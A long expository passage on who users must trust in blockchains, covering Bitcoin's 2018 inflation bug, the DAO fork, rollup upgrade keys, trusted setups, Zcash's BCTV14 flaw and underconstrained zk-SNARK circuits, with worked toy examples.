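Measures of mining concentration count different things, so they are easy to misread. De Filippi and Loveluck reported in 2016 that large mining pools, mostly Chinese, controlled over 75 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power. This is less alarming than GHash's share two years earlier, since several pools would have had to conspire. But pools can have a common owner. Between October 2016 and early 2021, pools affiliated with the hardware maker Bitmain together consistently had about 30 per cent or more.

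Ferreira writes in *The Myths of Blockchain Governance* that Bitmain controls about 75 per cent of the market for Bitcoin mining machines. That is close to the 74.5 per cent in Bitmain's 2018 prospectus, so the figure may be out of date. A large market share lets a manufacturer favour some customers over others, but doesn't automatically give it control of the machines it has sold. A mining pool, by contrast, chooses which transactions its members' machines record.

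Ethereum replaced miners in 2022 with validators, who deposit ether, its currency, as security and vote on blocks. Validators with more than a third of the deposits can stop the network from finalising blocks, and those with two-thirds can finalise a block without the rest. The same thresholds apply to the programs that validators run, called clients. If validators with two-thirds of the deposits use the same client, a bug in it could lead them to finalise a block that breaks the rules, even if they are all honest. Counting independent validators would miss this danger, because thousands of them may depend on one team of programmers.

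### A bug disclosed in two stages

In September 2018 Bitcoin's core developers learned of a flaw that could have let miners create coins from nothing. Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) traces it to two changes in the software. When nodes received a block, they originally checked that no transaction in it spent the same coin twice. Developers removed this check in version 0.14 to save time, since a later step would still catch the error, although the node would then crash. In version 0.15 they rewrote the later step, which now often confirmed only that a coin existed, not that it was still unspent. A miner could therefore have spent one coin twice in a single transaction, and nodes running the software would have accepted it.

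The developers' timeline for 17 September shows how they handled it (all times are UTC):

- At 14:57 they received a report that described the flaw only as a way to crash nodes.
- At 17:47 the developer Matt Corallo realised that it also allowed inflation.
- At 20:30 he gave a patch to the managers of a mining pool, Slushpool, but told them only about the crashes. The pool had installed it by 20:48.
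- At 21:57 the developers published the patch, again mentioning only the crashes.

The developers explained afterwards that they had wanted people to upgrade before an attacker learned how serious the flaw was. The inflation risk stayed secret for about three days. According to Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144*, several developers who reviewed the patch worked out the risk for themselves. Bitcoin Core published the full account after someone revealed the danger on a public forum. By then its developers believed that miners with more than half of the computing power had upgraded, and they knew of no attempt to exploit the flaw.

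The developers announced a serious flaw at once and withheld a worse one, which they disclosed before everyone was safe. Lehdonvirta's version, in which they presented the patch as routine maintenance and told the truth once everyone had installed it, is therefore too harsh. But he is right that users depended on the developers. For three days a few people knew of a flaw that could have destroyed the value of everybody's coins, and users had to rely on them not to exploit it or sell first. Earlier disclosure would have reduced this dependence but would also have helped attackers. Open code limited how long the flaw could stay secret, but the faulty code had been public through versions 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16 before anyone reported it.

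### Ethereum takes back a theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and its investors voted on what to buy. According to DuPont (2017), between 10,000 and 20,000 investors contributed almost 12 million ether, about 14 per cent of the supply. The fund's website stated that the code would prevail if it conflicted with the fund's plain-language description.

In June 2016 an attacker found that The DAO's contract paid out ether before it updated the recipient's balance. The attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly by requesting another payment before the update. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $60 million. Someone claiming to be the attacker wrote that the withdrawals were legitimate because the code permitted them. Ethereum had run the contract according to its rules, so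 any remedy had to override those rules.

The proposed remedy was a hard fork, a rule change that older software rejects. It would move all the ether in the DAO and its offshoots to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. Five days before the fork, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision. An online poll called carbonvote would therefore set the default in Geth, the leading client. Opponents could still choose the old rules, but anyone who installed the update and left the settings alone would accept the poll's result.

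In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd had asked how anyone could measure community support or know that nobody had rigged a poll. Ethereum had no settled answer, and the effect of a vote evidently depended on whether influential people accepted it. According to Ferreira, a later proposal to change Ethereum's mining algorithm won 93 per cent in a community vote, but developers shelved it after opposition from financial applications and signs of disapproval from Buterin.

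On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, called it an "irregular state change" and reported that roughly 85 per cent of miners had joined. The attacker's withdrawals remained in the record and other people's payments stood, so Ferreira's claim that the fork "effectively rewrote history" is misleading. The fork changed who could use the ether from then on, as a court order might, but without any of the procedures a court must follow.

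Some users refused the fork, kept the chain running under the old rules as Ethereum Classic, and published a declaration of independence. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) told everyone who had held ether before the split that they now had coins on both chains. Ethereum Classic immediately lost about 90 per cent of its nodes and took two days to return to its normal speed.

### Whether developers owe users a duty

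Angela Walch, a law professor, argued in *In Code(rs) We Trust* (2019) that the leading developers of public blockchains resemble fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, such as a trustee or company director. These duties usually arise when one person has discretion over something valuable to others who can't easily supervise them. Walch argued that core developers are in this position because their decisions affect other people's property and most users can't judge the code. A duty of loyalty, for instance, would have barred the developers in 2018 from profiting from what they knew about the inflation bug.

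Critics object that many developers are volunteers, that the group keeps changing, and that fear of lawsuits would drive away the people who fix bugs. Lack of pay is a weak defence, since unpaid trustees have duties too. It is harder to say whose interests developers should serve when users disagree. Any decision in the block size dispute would have disappointed someone, and a duty to everybody might have required little more than being honest and even-handed. Developers can also reply that users accept their code voluntarily, but this defence is weaker when users install an urgent patch without knowing what it fixes.

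The English courts considered the question in *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*. Tulip Trading was a company associated with Craig Wright, an Australian who claimed to be Nakamoto. It said hackers had deprived it of the keys to about 111,000 bitcoins, and it sued developers of Bitcoin and related networks to make them write a patch to restore its control. In 2022 the High Court found no serious issue to try. The judge described the developers as a fluctuating group and noted that helping one owner might harm others, such as a rival claimant to the same coins.

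The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in February 2023. It held that Tulip had a realistic argument, because developers who control the software make discretionary decisions on behalf of the owners. The developers denied having that much control, and the court thought only a trial could settle the facts. It didn't find that the duty exists. In 2024 the High Court ruled in a separate case that Wright was not Nakamoto, and Tulip dropped its claim, so the trial never took place.

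Tulip wanted something much like the DAO reversal, but backed by a court order instead of a poll. A legal duty to provide it would give theft victims some of the protection that bank customers have. It would also require developers to have and use the power to reassign coins, a power that Bitcoin was designed to give no one.

### The keys to a rollup

ZK rollups appear to leave much less to anyone's discretion, because the operator has to prove that the results follow the rules. A smart contract on the main chain, called the verifier, rejects the results if the proof fails. An operator who wants to steal coins therefore has to defeat the proof system.

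But the verifier is itself a program, and developers usually want to be able to repair or improve it, so they commonly give users a permanent address that forwards requests to the current version. Whoever holds the upgrade key can point that address to a different program, including one that accepts false proofs or pays out the deposits. The mathematics would still be sound, but it would no longer protect users. Buterin's conclusion that a ZK rollup's operator can't cause a safety failure therefore depends on who can replace the verifier, as well as who wrote it.

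Larger projects divide this power among the members of a security council, who can make emergency changes if enough of them sign. Under the arrangements that ZKsync, a ZK rollup, introduced in 2024, an emergency upgrade needs approval from nine of twelve council members, five of eight "guardians" and the project's foundation. If each member independently has a 20 per cent chance of failing, as assumed in the comparison of trust models above, at least nine of the twelve council members would join in a theft about once in 16,000 cases. The council can't act if four or more members refuse to sign or lose their keys, which would happen 21 per cent of the time at the same failure rate. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk that the council can't make an emergency change when one is needed. A shared cause of failure, such as a government order to all the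 members, would increase both risks.

The other safeguard is a delay before upgrades take effect. L2BEAT, a website that assesses rollups, grades them in stages from 0 to 2 according to how well users are protected from the people in charge. At Stage 1, users must have at least seven days to withdraw before an ordinary upgrade that they don't want, but a security council can act immediately. At Stage 2, users must have at least thirty days, and the council can act immediately only on a bug that the blockchain itself can detect. The delay helps only if users can withdraw without the operator's help and before the upgrade takes effect. If the withdrawal and the upgrade both take seven days, a user who reads the announcement a day late cannot get out in time.

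If the project removed the upgrade keys, users would no longer depend on the council, but nobody could repair a mistake in the verifier. Keeping the keys makes sense while the code is new, as long as the project tells users that the proof protects them from the operator but not from the council.

### What users can refuse

Defenders of blockchains can point out that a bank's customers have no comparable protections. Customers can't inspect the bank's software, keep the old rules when it adopts new ones, or copy its records and start a rival with everyone's balance intact. In 2016, dissenting holders of ether kept the old rules and started a rival blockchain from the copied records, with everyone's balance intact.

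The right to refuse has also defeated powerful groups. *Blockchains, Coordination and Forks* describes the New York Agreement of May 2017, in which developers and miners agreed to adopt SegWit, an upgrade that fits more transactions into a block, and then raise the block size limit to two megabytes in November. Some users had threatened to enforce SegWit whether or not the miners agreed, and Lehdonvirta thinks that even the threat affected the outcome. SegWit took effect, but the increase to two megabytes never did. Supporters of larger blocks, including Bitmain, had already left for a new currency, Bitcoin Cash. A bank would probably not have met such resistance to a change that its management and largest shareholders agreed on. Nabilou, a specialist in financial law, thinks Bitcoin has been largely successful in dealing with crises that might have destroyed it.

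Lehdonvirta objects that leaving is a collective decision. A person who moves to a new chain alone has nobody to trade with there, so everybody may dislike a rule and still stay. A fork also can't duplicate things outside the blockchain. If a token represents a share in a company, a split produces two tokens for the same share, and somebody has to decide which one counts. Somebody also has to decide which chain keeps the name. Exchanges decided which chain would keep Bitcoin's trading symbol after the 2017 split, and the Ethereum Foundation owns the Ethereum trademark. The dissenters in Ethereum's 2016 split kept the original rules but had to call their currency something else.

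He goes further with what he calls the governance paradox, asking why a community that has created a fair way of making rules would still need a blockchain when it could supervise an ordinary server. One answer is that making rules fairly doesn't ensure that administrators apply them. A blockchain lets users check each transaction against the rules and reject a violation without waiting for an election or a court. It can't make the rules fair or force a developer to write the code that users have voted for.

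Users can refuse a change most effectively when they know about it in advance. Bitcoin's users had months to resist larger blocks in 2017. In 2013 the developers and BTC Guild had decided what to do before most users knew there was a problem, and in 2018 users who insisted on understanding the patch before installing it would have stayed vulnerable for longer. Depositors in a rollup are in an even weaker position, because an immediate upgrade can empty the contract that holds their coins before they can object.

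## Protocol designers and the assumptions they choose

Even if a rollup's developers destroyed their upgrade keys, so that nobody could replace the verifier, the guarantee would still depend on the proof system being sound. Users have to trust the cryptographers who designed it for that. These designers hold no keys and handle no coins, but a mistake in one of their papers can let an attacker prove false statements to every verifier built from it.

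### What a security proof delivers

Cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could break a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. They seldom prove outright that nobody can break it. The protocol modulo 77 is small enough to show how such an argument works. The prover's secret was 10, a square root of 23 modulo 77, and 77 is 7 × 11. Real protocols use a number so large that nobody knows a practical way to factor it.

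Suppose a machine can find square roots modulo 77. A person who doesn't know the factors of 77 picks 45, squares it, and gives the machine the remainder, 23. But 23 has four square roots modulo 77 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the machine can't tell which one the person started from, so half the time it will return 10 or 67. If it returns 10, the person subtracts it from 45 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Finding a shared factor is easy even for huge numbers. If the machine returns 32 or 45, the person learns nothing and tries another number. Anyone who can extract the provers' secrets can therefore factor the number, so extracting the secrets is hard if factoring is hard.

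The argument assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. People believe it because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades and published none that works on ordinary computers. A proof also has to describe attackers correctly. Many proofs about recent systems use the generic group model, in which an attacker can combine encoded numbers but can't exploit the encoding, although a real attacker can try. Finally, the proof has to be free of errors and apply to the protocol that programmers actually build. Hardly any users can judge these matters, and few programmers can for the newer systems.

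Blockchains mostly use a kind of proof called a zk-SNARK, a single short message that anyone can check quickly, however long the computation was. Designers accept a weaker kind of soundness to make the proof this short. In the protocol modulo 77, even a cheat with unlimited computing power passes each round at most half the time. With a zk-SNARK, convincing proofs of false statements exist, and soundness means only that nobody can feasibly find one.

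### How a trusted setup works

To make a zk-SNARK, a designer writes the computation as a circuit, a set of equations, and encodes the equations in a few polynomials, formulas such as *x*² or 3*x* + 4. If the prover did the computation correctly, two of these polynomials are identical. Comparing them in full would take too long, so the verifier compares their values at a single point. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points. For example, *x*² and 3*x* + 4 agree only when *x* is 4, where both are 16, and when *x* is −1, where both are 1. If the point is chosen at random from about 10^76 possibilities, a false claim about a million-step computation has almost no chance of passing, provided the prover doesn't know the point in advance.

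A trusted setup chooses the point once, for everybody, and hides it. The steps below use tiny numbers and arithmetic modulo 23.

1. Somebody picks a secret number *s*, say 4.
2. They encode *s* and its square by raising 2 to those powers. 2^4 is 16, and 2^16 leaves a remainder of 9, so they publish 16 and 9 as the public parameters.
3. They destroy *s*. Working back from the 16 to the 4 is called the discrete logarithm problem. It is trivial modulo 23, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it on ordinary computers with numbers of the size that real systems use.
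4. A prover combines the published values to evaluate polynomials at the hidden point. To encode 3*s* + 4, for example, the prover multiplies 16 × 16 × 16 by 2^4, which leaves 9.
5. The verifier compares the encoded results. Real systems do this on elliptic curves with an operation called a pairing, which lets anyone check a multiplication between two encoded numbers without decoding them.

When *s* is 4, *s*² and 3*s* + 4 are both encoded as 9, so a verifier would wrongly accept that the two formulas are the same. Someone who had kept the value of *s* could have chosen 3*x* + 4 for that reason. With real parameters, anyone who keeps *s* can prove any false statement. The designer of Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random-number generator, could have had a similar hidden advantage.

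Designers reduce this danger by having several people generate *s* together. The first participant publishes encoded powers of a secret *s*₁. The next changes each of them so that the hidden number becomes *s*₁ × *s*₂, and the rest continue the same way. Each participant adds evidence that they followed the rules, then destroys their own number. Recovering *s* takes all the numbers, so the setup rests on only a 1-of-N assumption, as Vac's *The infinite inflation glitch* explains.

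A corrupt setup endangers some guarantees more than others. If the people who ran the setup for the cryptocurrency Zcash were malicious, they could forge money, but Fuchsbauer (2017) argues informally in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* that they still couldn't see who paid whom.

### What it costs to do without one

Early zk-SNARKs, and the widely used Groth16, need a new setup for every circuit, so changing a single rule means gathering the participants again. *PLONK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019) presented a system whose setup is universal, so many circuits can share it, and updatable, so newcomers can add their own secrets later. A user who distrusts every earlier participant can contribute a secret and be the one honest party the setup needs.

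Other designs have no secret to destroy. In a STARK, the prover commits to a long list of values with a hash function and reveals a random sample of them. The proof is much longer because it has to contain the sampled values and enough hashes to show that they match the commitment.

| Proof system | Trusted setup | Typical proof size | Main mathematical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | One for each circuit | About 200 bytes | Pairings on elliptic curves |
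| PLONK, as first published | One for many circuits | Somewhat over half a kilobyte | Pairings and a hash function |
| Halo 2, as Zcash uses it | None | A few kilobytes | Elliptic curves and a hash function |
| STARKs | None | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | A hash function |

Proof size matters on a blockchain because thousands of nodes receive every proof and users pay for the space. A 100-kilobyte STARK takes up as much space as 500 Groth16 proofs. Some developers therefore make a STARK, then make a Groth16 proof that the STARK is valid, and publish only the Groth16 proof. This saves money but brings back the trusted setup, and users who have heard only about the STARK may not realise this.

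### An error that honest participants could not prevent

Zcash, launched in 2016, shows that a setup can go wrong even if every participant is honest. Its shielded transactions hide the sender, recipient and amount, and each carries a zk-SNARK showing that it creates no money. The first version used BCTV14, a proof system named after Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza, who had modified an earlier system, Pinocchio, to make it faster.

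According to the Electric Coin Company (2019), which developed Zcash, BCTV14 had no security proof of its own and relied mainly on Pinocchio's proof and the similarity between the two systems. The modified protocol had first appeared only in a technical report, not in the peer-reviewed paper that many later works cited. *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK* (Parno, 2015), by one of Pinocchio's designers, described an error in the protocol and warned that fixing it would make the performance figures in several published papers inaccurate. Parno missed a second error, as did Zcash's own cryptographers when they attempted a security proof in a paper about their joint setup.

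Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the company, found the second error on 1 March 2018. Hackett (2019) reports in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* that Gabizon was tidying up his slides for a conference on Curaçao the next day. His talk was about the setup paper.

The BCTV14 parameter generation procedure produced extra encoded values that the prover never needed, and these let a cheating prover bypass one of the verifier's consistency checks. Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, shows that anyone with these values and a valid proof of one statement could make a proof of any other statement about the same circuit. An attacker could thus have made one honest transaction and used its proof to forge another that created coins. The attack didn't require knowing *s*, so it would have worked even if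 the participants had destroyed their secrets.

The files that Zcash users downloaded did not contain the extra values, but the setup transcript, which the company had put online, did. A public transcript lets outsiders check that participants followed the procedure. In this case the procedure itself was flawed, and publishing the transcript gave attackers the values they needed.

Gabizon told a colleague, Sean Bowe, and they told the chief executive and the chief technology officer. The four kept the secret even from the company's other engineers. They took the transcript offline and pretended somebody had deleted it by accident. Gabizon proposed an emergency hard fork to new parameters, but the group preferred Bowe's plan to hide the repair inside Sapling, an upgrade that would move Zcash to Groth16. Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018, nearly eight months after the discovery.

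In November the company warned the developers of two other cryptocurrencies, Horizen and Komodo, but refused to explain the flaw to them. It calculated that this would cover more than two-thirds of the affected capital and that telling smaller projects would create more risk than it removed. The scientists who wrote BCTV14 heard about the flaw in January 2019, and the public learned of it on 5 February. Zcash's users had relied for eleven months on a few people who knew how the forgery worked, compared with the roughly three days that Bitcoin's developers hid their inflation bug.

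The choice of Groth16 to replace BCTV14 shows how hard it is to rank proof systems by their assumptions. According to libsnark, a software library that implements both systems, Groth16 is faster and has shorter proofs but relies on stronger security assumptions. A stronger assumption is more likely to be false. But several cryptographers had independently proved Groth16 secure under its assumptions, while nobody had given a proper security proof for BCTV14 as published. Gabizon later proved a version without the extra values secure in the generic group model, subject to a condition on the polynomials.

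### Why nobody could rule out past forgery

Anyone who runs a Bitcoin node can add up all the coins, but Zcash hides the amounts of its shielded coins, so nobody can total them. A counterfeit shielded coin would carry a proof that passed every check, and after its owner spent it, other users would unknowingly hold it.

Observers could still see how much the shielded pool should contain, because coins enter and leave it through public transactions. If more coins come out than went in, somebody has forged some. The company watched this total and saw no sign of counterfeiting, but the test can miss a lot of it. Suppose honest users have put 1,000 coins into the pool, and a forger creates 100 and withdraws them. The total falls to 900, just as it would if an honest user had withdrawn 100. The shortage would appear only when the last honest users tried to withdraw their coins, and it might never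 appear if the forger kept the forged coins in the pool.

The Electric Coin Company gave other reasons for believing that nobody had exploited the flaw. Few people had downloaded the transcript, discovering the flaw required skills that very few people have, and the company's staff looked for a particular trace that an attack might have left and didn't find it. These reasons make abuse unlikely, but the scarcity of skill also helps explain why the error survived for years, since hardly anyone could have found it on the users' behalf.

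The same doubt returned when Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) disclosed, in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, a mistake in a later Zcash circuit that had allowed undetectable forgery for four years. They acknowledged that cryptography alone could not show whether anyone had exploited it. The circuit used Halo 2, which needs no trusted setup, so removing the setup had not prevented the problem.

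### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

Groth16 needs no challenges from the verifier because the setup has already fixed the secret evaluation point. PLONK, Halo 2 and STARKs use random challenges, which the Fiat–Shamir transform derives by hashing the statement and the prover's earlier messages instead of relying on the verifier's randomness.

When a person tosses the coins, twenty rounds of the protocol modulo 77 leave a cheat with less than one chance in a million. Replacing the coins with a hash lets the cheat start again in private as often as they like, because nobody else is present. They can try a million openings on a laptop in seconds and publish only the one that worked. Designers therefore aim for a much smaller chance of cheating successfully on each attempt, commonly around one in 2^100 or less.

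Security proofs for the transform usually replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary source that answers each new query with fresh coin tosses. A real hash function is a short public program, which a prover can use in ways that would be impossible with coin tosses. In *How to prove false statements part 2* (Cryptography Engineering, 2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green, a founding scientist of Zcash, warns that idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

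For decades the known examples were protocols that cryptographers had designed to fail. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published "How to Prove False Statements", which Green's post discusses. They attacked a protocol of a standard type, based on GKR, a method named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. In GKR, a computation runs in layers. The verifier uses random points to reduce the claimed output to a claim about the previous layer, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs, which it can check directly.

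The attack exploits the same weakness that makes a leaked setup secret dangerous. A prover who knows the checking point early enough can construct a false claim that passes. Here the circuit contains a copy of the hash function, so it can compute the checking point and adjust its own calculation to make the false claim hold there. Khovratovich and his colleagues showed that this works for any hash function the designers might choose. They also showed that an attacker can rewrite an ordinary circuit so that it computes exactly the same results but has an acceptable proof of a wrong result. Testing the rewritten circuit on sample inputs would not reveal the change.

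The result didn't break any hash function, and it doesn't affect Groth16, which doesn't use the transform. The attacker needs a circuit built for the purpose and large enough to compute the hash, so the attack doesn't apply directly to a circuit that honest designers wrote and fixed beforehand. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the situation "highly contrived" and predicts no practical attack, but acknowledges that the result rules out a general proof that the transform is secure. That assessment seems right for a currency whose users all rely on one published circuit, but it is less reassuring for a service that will prove the output of any program a customer submits, or for an inspector who lets the inspected party write the circuit.

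Designers can respond by choosing a hash function too complex for the permitted circuits to compute, or by limiting the circuits. They can also require someone other than the prover to write or review the circuit. Using a reviewer adds another party to trust. Limiting the circuits doesn't, but someone still has to judge whether the limit is tight enough. Cryptographers have also begun to propose changes to the transform itself.

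### Quantum computers and the setup secret

Every system in the table except STARKs depends on the difficulty of discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms quickly, but it is uncertain when anyone will build one large enough. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking the 256-bit curves typical of blockchains would take fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit built from many physical qubits, and a Toffoli gate is a basic operation that takes many resources to perform reliably. Bloomberg Law's *Google Paper Warns Crypto on Quantum Risk Ahead of 2029 Timeline* (2026) noted that the researchers, most of them at Google, did not suggest that such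 a machine exists today.

An attacker who computes one Bitcoin user's private key can steal that user's coins, but recovering a setup secret would do wider damage. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) warns that a quantum computer could extract the secret from the public parameters. QRL's *Two Papers Just Changed the Quantum Threat Conversation* adds that after using the quantum computer once, the attacker could forge proofs on ordinary machines for as long as anyone accepted those parameters. QRL develops a quantum-resistant cryptocurrency and has an interest in publicizing the threat, but the reasoning is sound, because anyone who works back from the 16 to the 4 in the toy example has the secret permanently.

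Honest participants in the setup can't prevent this. They destroyed their own numbers, but the published values still determine *s*, so that protects *s* only while nobody can decode those values. The 1-of-N assumption about people has always also depended on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. If they turn out not to be, the protection from every participant fails at once, whether there were six of them or six thousand.

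Halo 2 has no setup secret, but a quantum computer could break the elliptic curves it uses. A designer worried about this can use STARKs, which rely on hash functions, for which nobody knows a comparable quantum shortcut, but has to accept longer proofs. A forgery made in the future can't undo a payment that nodes checked years earlier. But somebody who first checks a stored elliptic-curve proof after such a quantum computer exists can't rely on it without separate evidence that it was made before then.

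### What surviving attack is worth

Cryptographers can reasonably reject the complaint that users are just believing experts, because they publish their assumptions and constructions for anyone to attack, and a successful attack can make a researcher's career. Outsiders can't test a bank's promise that its staff won't alter the records in the same way. If a published assumption survives years of attempts to break it, users have evidence for it that they couldn't get from a private promise.

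Years without a published error are stronger evidence that a construction is sound if reviewers were likely to find and publish any error it had. Suppose, for illustration, that a new construction has a 30 per cent chance of containing a serious error. If reviewers would find and publish an existing error with a probability of 20 per cent each year, four years without a published error reduce that chance to about 15 per cent. If the probability is only 2 per cent a year, because few people read the paper closely, the chance is still about 28 per cent after four years.

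Factoring and discrete logarithms are among the heavily attacked problems, at least for ordinary computers. Thousands of mathematicians have worked on them, and enormous sums of money depend on whether they are hard. Much of the attention given to BCTV14 went into using the construction, although it looked similarly well tested from outside because it was public, many papers built on it, and experts had examined it for four years. Readers could have taken the error Parno found in 2015 as a warning that its resemblance to Pinocchio wasn't a substitute for a proof. A designer who says a system rests on well-tested mathematics may be right about the hard problem and still be asking users to trust a construction that few people have tested.

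Publication also doesn't guarantee that whoever finds a flaw will report it. Gabizon reported the one he found to the company that employed him. Someone else could have sold forged coins, and the more valuable a system is, the more a finder can gain by keeping quiet. A lack of reported flaws is therefore better evidence of security in systems where an attack would be visible. A thief who could forge Bitcoin signatures would have to move coins in public, and their owners would complain. A forger in Zcash's first shielded pool could have withdrawn money slowly without being noticed, as long as honest users left enough coins in the pool to cover the withdrawals.

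## Implementers and the code that checks proofs

Users of a sound proof system still depend on the programmers who implement it. Programmers express a rule as equations, write the software that makes and checks proofs, and connect that software to the money or permission at stake. Any of them can make a mistake that lets false claims through, even if every formula in the original paper is correct.

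### From a sentence to a running check

Suppose a law requires employers to appoint one first-aider for every five employees. A company wants to show that it has enough first-aiders without revealing its payroll, so it publishes a commitment to the payroll and a proof of how many the law requires. The proof depends on several people's work.

1. Lawmakers write the rule. Theirs doesn't say whether 17 employees call for three first-aiders or four, and no proof will expose the ambiguity.
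2. A programmer turns the rule into a program, in this case one that divides the number of employees by five and rounds down. If the lawmakers meant to round up, the company can give a flawless proof that it follows the wrong rule.
3. A circuit developer rewrites the program as equations, which engineers call constraints. If the developer leaves one out, honest companies can still prove true results, so the software seems to work.
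4. A compiler converts the circuit into the form that the proof system needs. If its programmers made it too aggressive in simplifying circuits, it may delete a necessary constraint, and someone who rereads the original circuit won't notice.
5. The company runs the prover. It can alter this software, so the other parties mustn't rely on the prover being honest. The company itself relies on the prover's programmers, because predictable random numbers could leak its payroll through proofs that pass every check.
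6. A regulator runs the verifier. If its programmers forgot a check, it still accepts every honest proof, and only a cheat would find out.

Developers can avoid writing a circuit for every rule by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. Its makers write one large circuit that checks a processor's instructions, and anyone can then prove the result of a program written in an ordinary programming language. This saves work and removes many chances for error, but all the zkVM's users are exposed if that one circuit lacks a constraint.

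### How a missing constraint lets a false answer through

Circuits can add and multiply but have no operation for whole-number division, so the prover does the division separately and supplies the quotient *q* and the remainder *r* for the circuit to check. For a company with 17 employees, an honest prover dividing by 5 supplies *q* = 3 and *r* = 2, and the circuit checks that 17 = 5*q* + *r*.

But *q* = 2 and *r* = 7 satisfy the same equation, so a company with only two first-aiders can prove that it needs only two. The proof is valid because numbers satisfying the equation do exist, but the answer is wrong because the developer forgot to require *r* to be below 5.

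A developer can add this requirement with the equation *r*(*r* − 1)(*r* − 2)(*r* − 3)(*r* − 4) = 0, which holds only if *r* is a whole number from 0 to 4. That rules out 7, but it isn't enough, because circuits use modular arithmetic. Modulo 23, for example, *q* = 8 and *r* = 0 also pass, because 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 17. The developer must also limit *q* to at most 3, so that 5*q* + *r* can't reach 23. With both limits, only the true answer passes. Real systems often use a modulus of about 77 digits, but a circuit without the limit on *q* still has the same kind of false solution, with an enormous *q*.

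Ordinary tests would probably miss both mistakes because they run the honest prover, which always supplies 3 and 2. To catch them, a tester has to write a dishonest prover. *Underconstrained Comparison Can Be Exploited to Drain Funds*, a finding by zkSecurity, a firm that audits such code, describes a similar flaw in a private trading system. A faulty comparison made division with remainder unsound, so a user could have evaded the check that they had enough money for a trade, then drained the system's entire balance of any token.

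### A study of 141 vulnerabilities

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024 in systems that use zk-SNARKs. They took the most serious flaws from 107 audit reports and added 16 public disclosures, along with entries from the bug trackers of popular projects. They classified each flaw by where it occurred, what caused it and which property of the proof it broke.

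| Where the flaw lay | Vulnerabilities | Broke soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 94 |
| Compiler | 6 | 2 |
| Setup, prover or verifier | 23 | 17 |
| Surrounding application | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 141 | 124 |

Of the flaws, 88 per cent could let a cheat prove something false. Of the rest, 14 could make the system fail on true statements and three could leak secrets. Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 were missing or inadequate constraints. In 34 circuits, developers had mistranslated the intended logic, and in 25 they had not restricted the inputs, sometimes because they expected another part of the system to do it. Eight flaws involved errors in modular arithmetic, such as the wraparound that lets *q* = 8 pass.

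The large share of circuit flaws partly reflects where auditors looked. Audits supplied 101 of the 141 cases, and 86 of those were in circuits. Bug trackers supplied 24, of which only three were in circuits and 11 were in the setup, prover or verifier. Many of the flaws were reported without a demonstration that anyone could exploit them.

In 2024 Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed criminal attack on a zk-SNARK, though they noted that an attack on a private system might leave no trace. By mid-2026 thieves had stolen from several such systems.

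### Claims left out of the hash

A programmer who implements the Fiat–Shamir transform has to decide which values go into the hash that produces the challenges. If the programmer leaves out a necessary value, a dishonest prover can compute the challenge first and choose that value afterwards.

Suppose a verifier combines two checks into one by testing whether *a* + *c* × *b* = 0, where *c* is the challenge and *a* and *b* measure the errors in two of the prover's claims. Both errors are zero if the claims are true. A cheating prover who must fix *a* and *b* before learning *c* will almost certainly fail, because a false pair passes for at most one value of *c*. But if the programmer left *b* out of the hash that produces *c*, the prover can compute *c* first and then choose *b* to pass the check. For example, if *a* is 6 and *c* turns out to be 3, setting *b* to −2 works.

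*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, reports mistakes of this kind in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The firm showed that a cheat could prove impossible claims, such as having a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Each fix took a line or two of code. Four of the teams responded in less than a week, but Ceno's developers took about four months.

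OtterSec partly blames the way cryptographers write papers. They usually describe and analyse a protocol in which a live verifier sends random challenges, and leave programmers to work out what to hash. The programmers may not understand the whole protocol, and those working on one component often assume that another component hashes a given value. Programmers also want to hash as little as possible because every hash slows the system down. Users therefore depend on a decision that the designer didn't make and that the programmer may not have recognised as important.

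An audit covers only the version of the code that the auditors read. In *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*, Sun (2026), a co-founder of the software company Axiom, describes a similar omission in the proof system for Starknet, a rollup that held about $400 million. zkSecurity had audited the code in July 2025, and part of the system had a machine-checked proof of correctness. Sun first wrote that the flaw had survived the audit, but later corrected this to say that programmers had introduced it in June 2026, when they reorganised the code and removed a check that the auditors had relied on.

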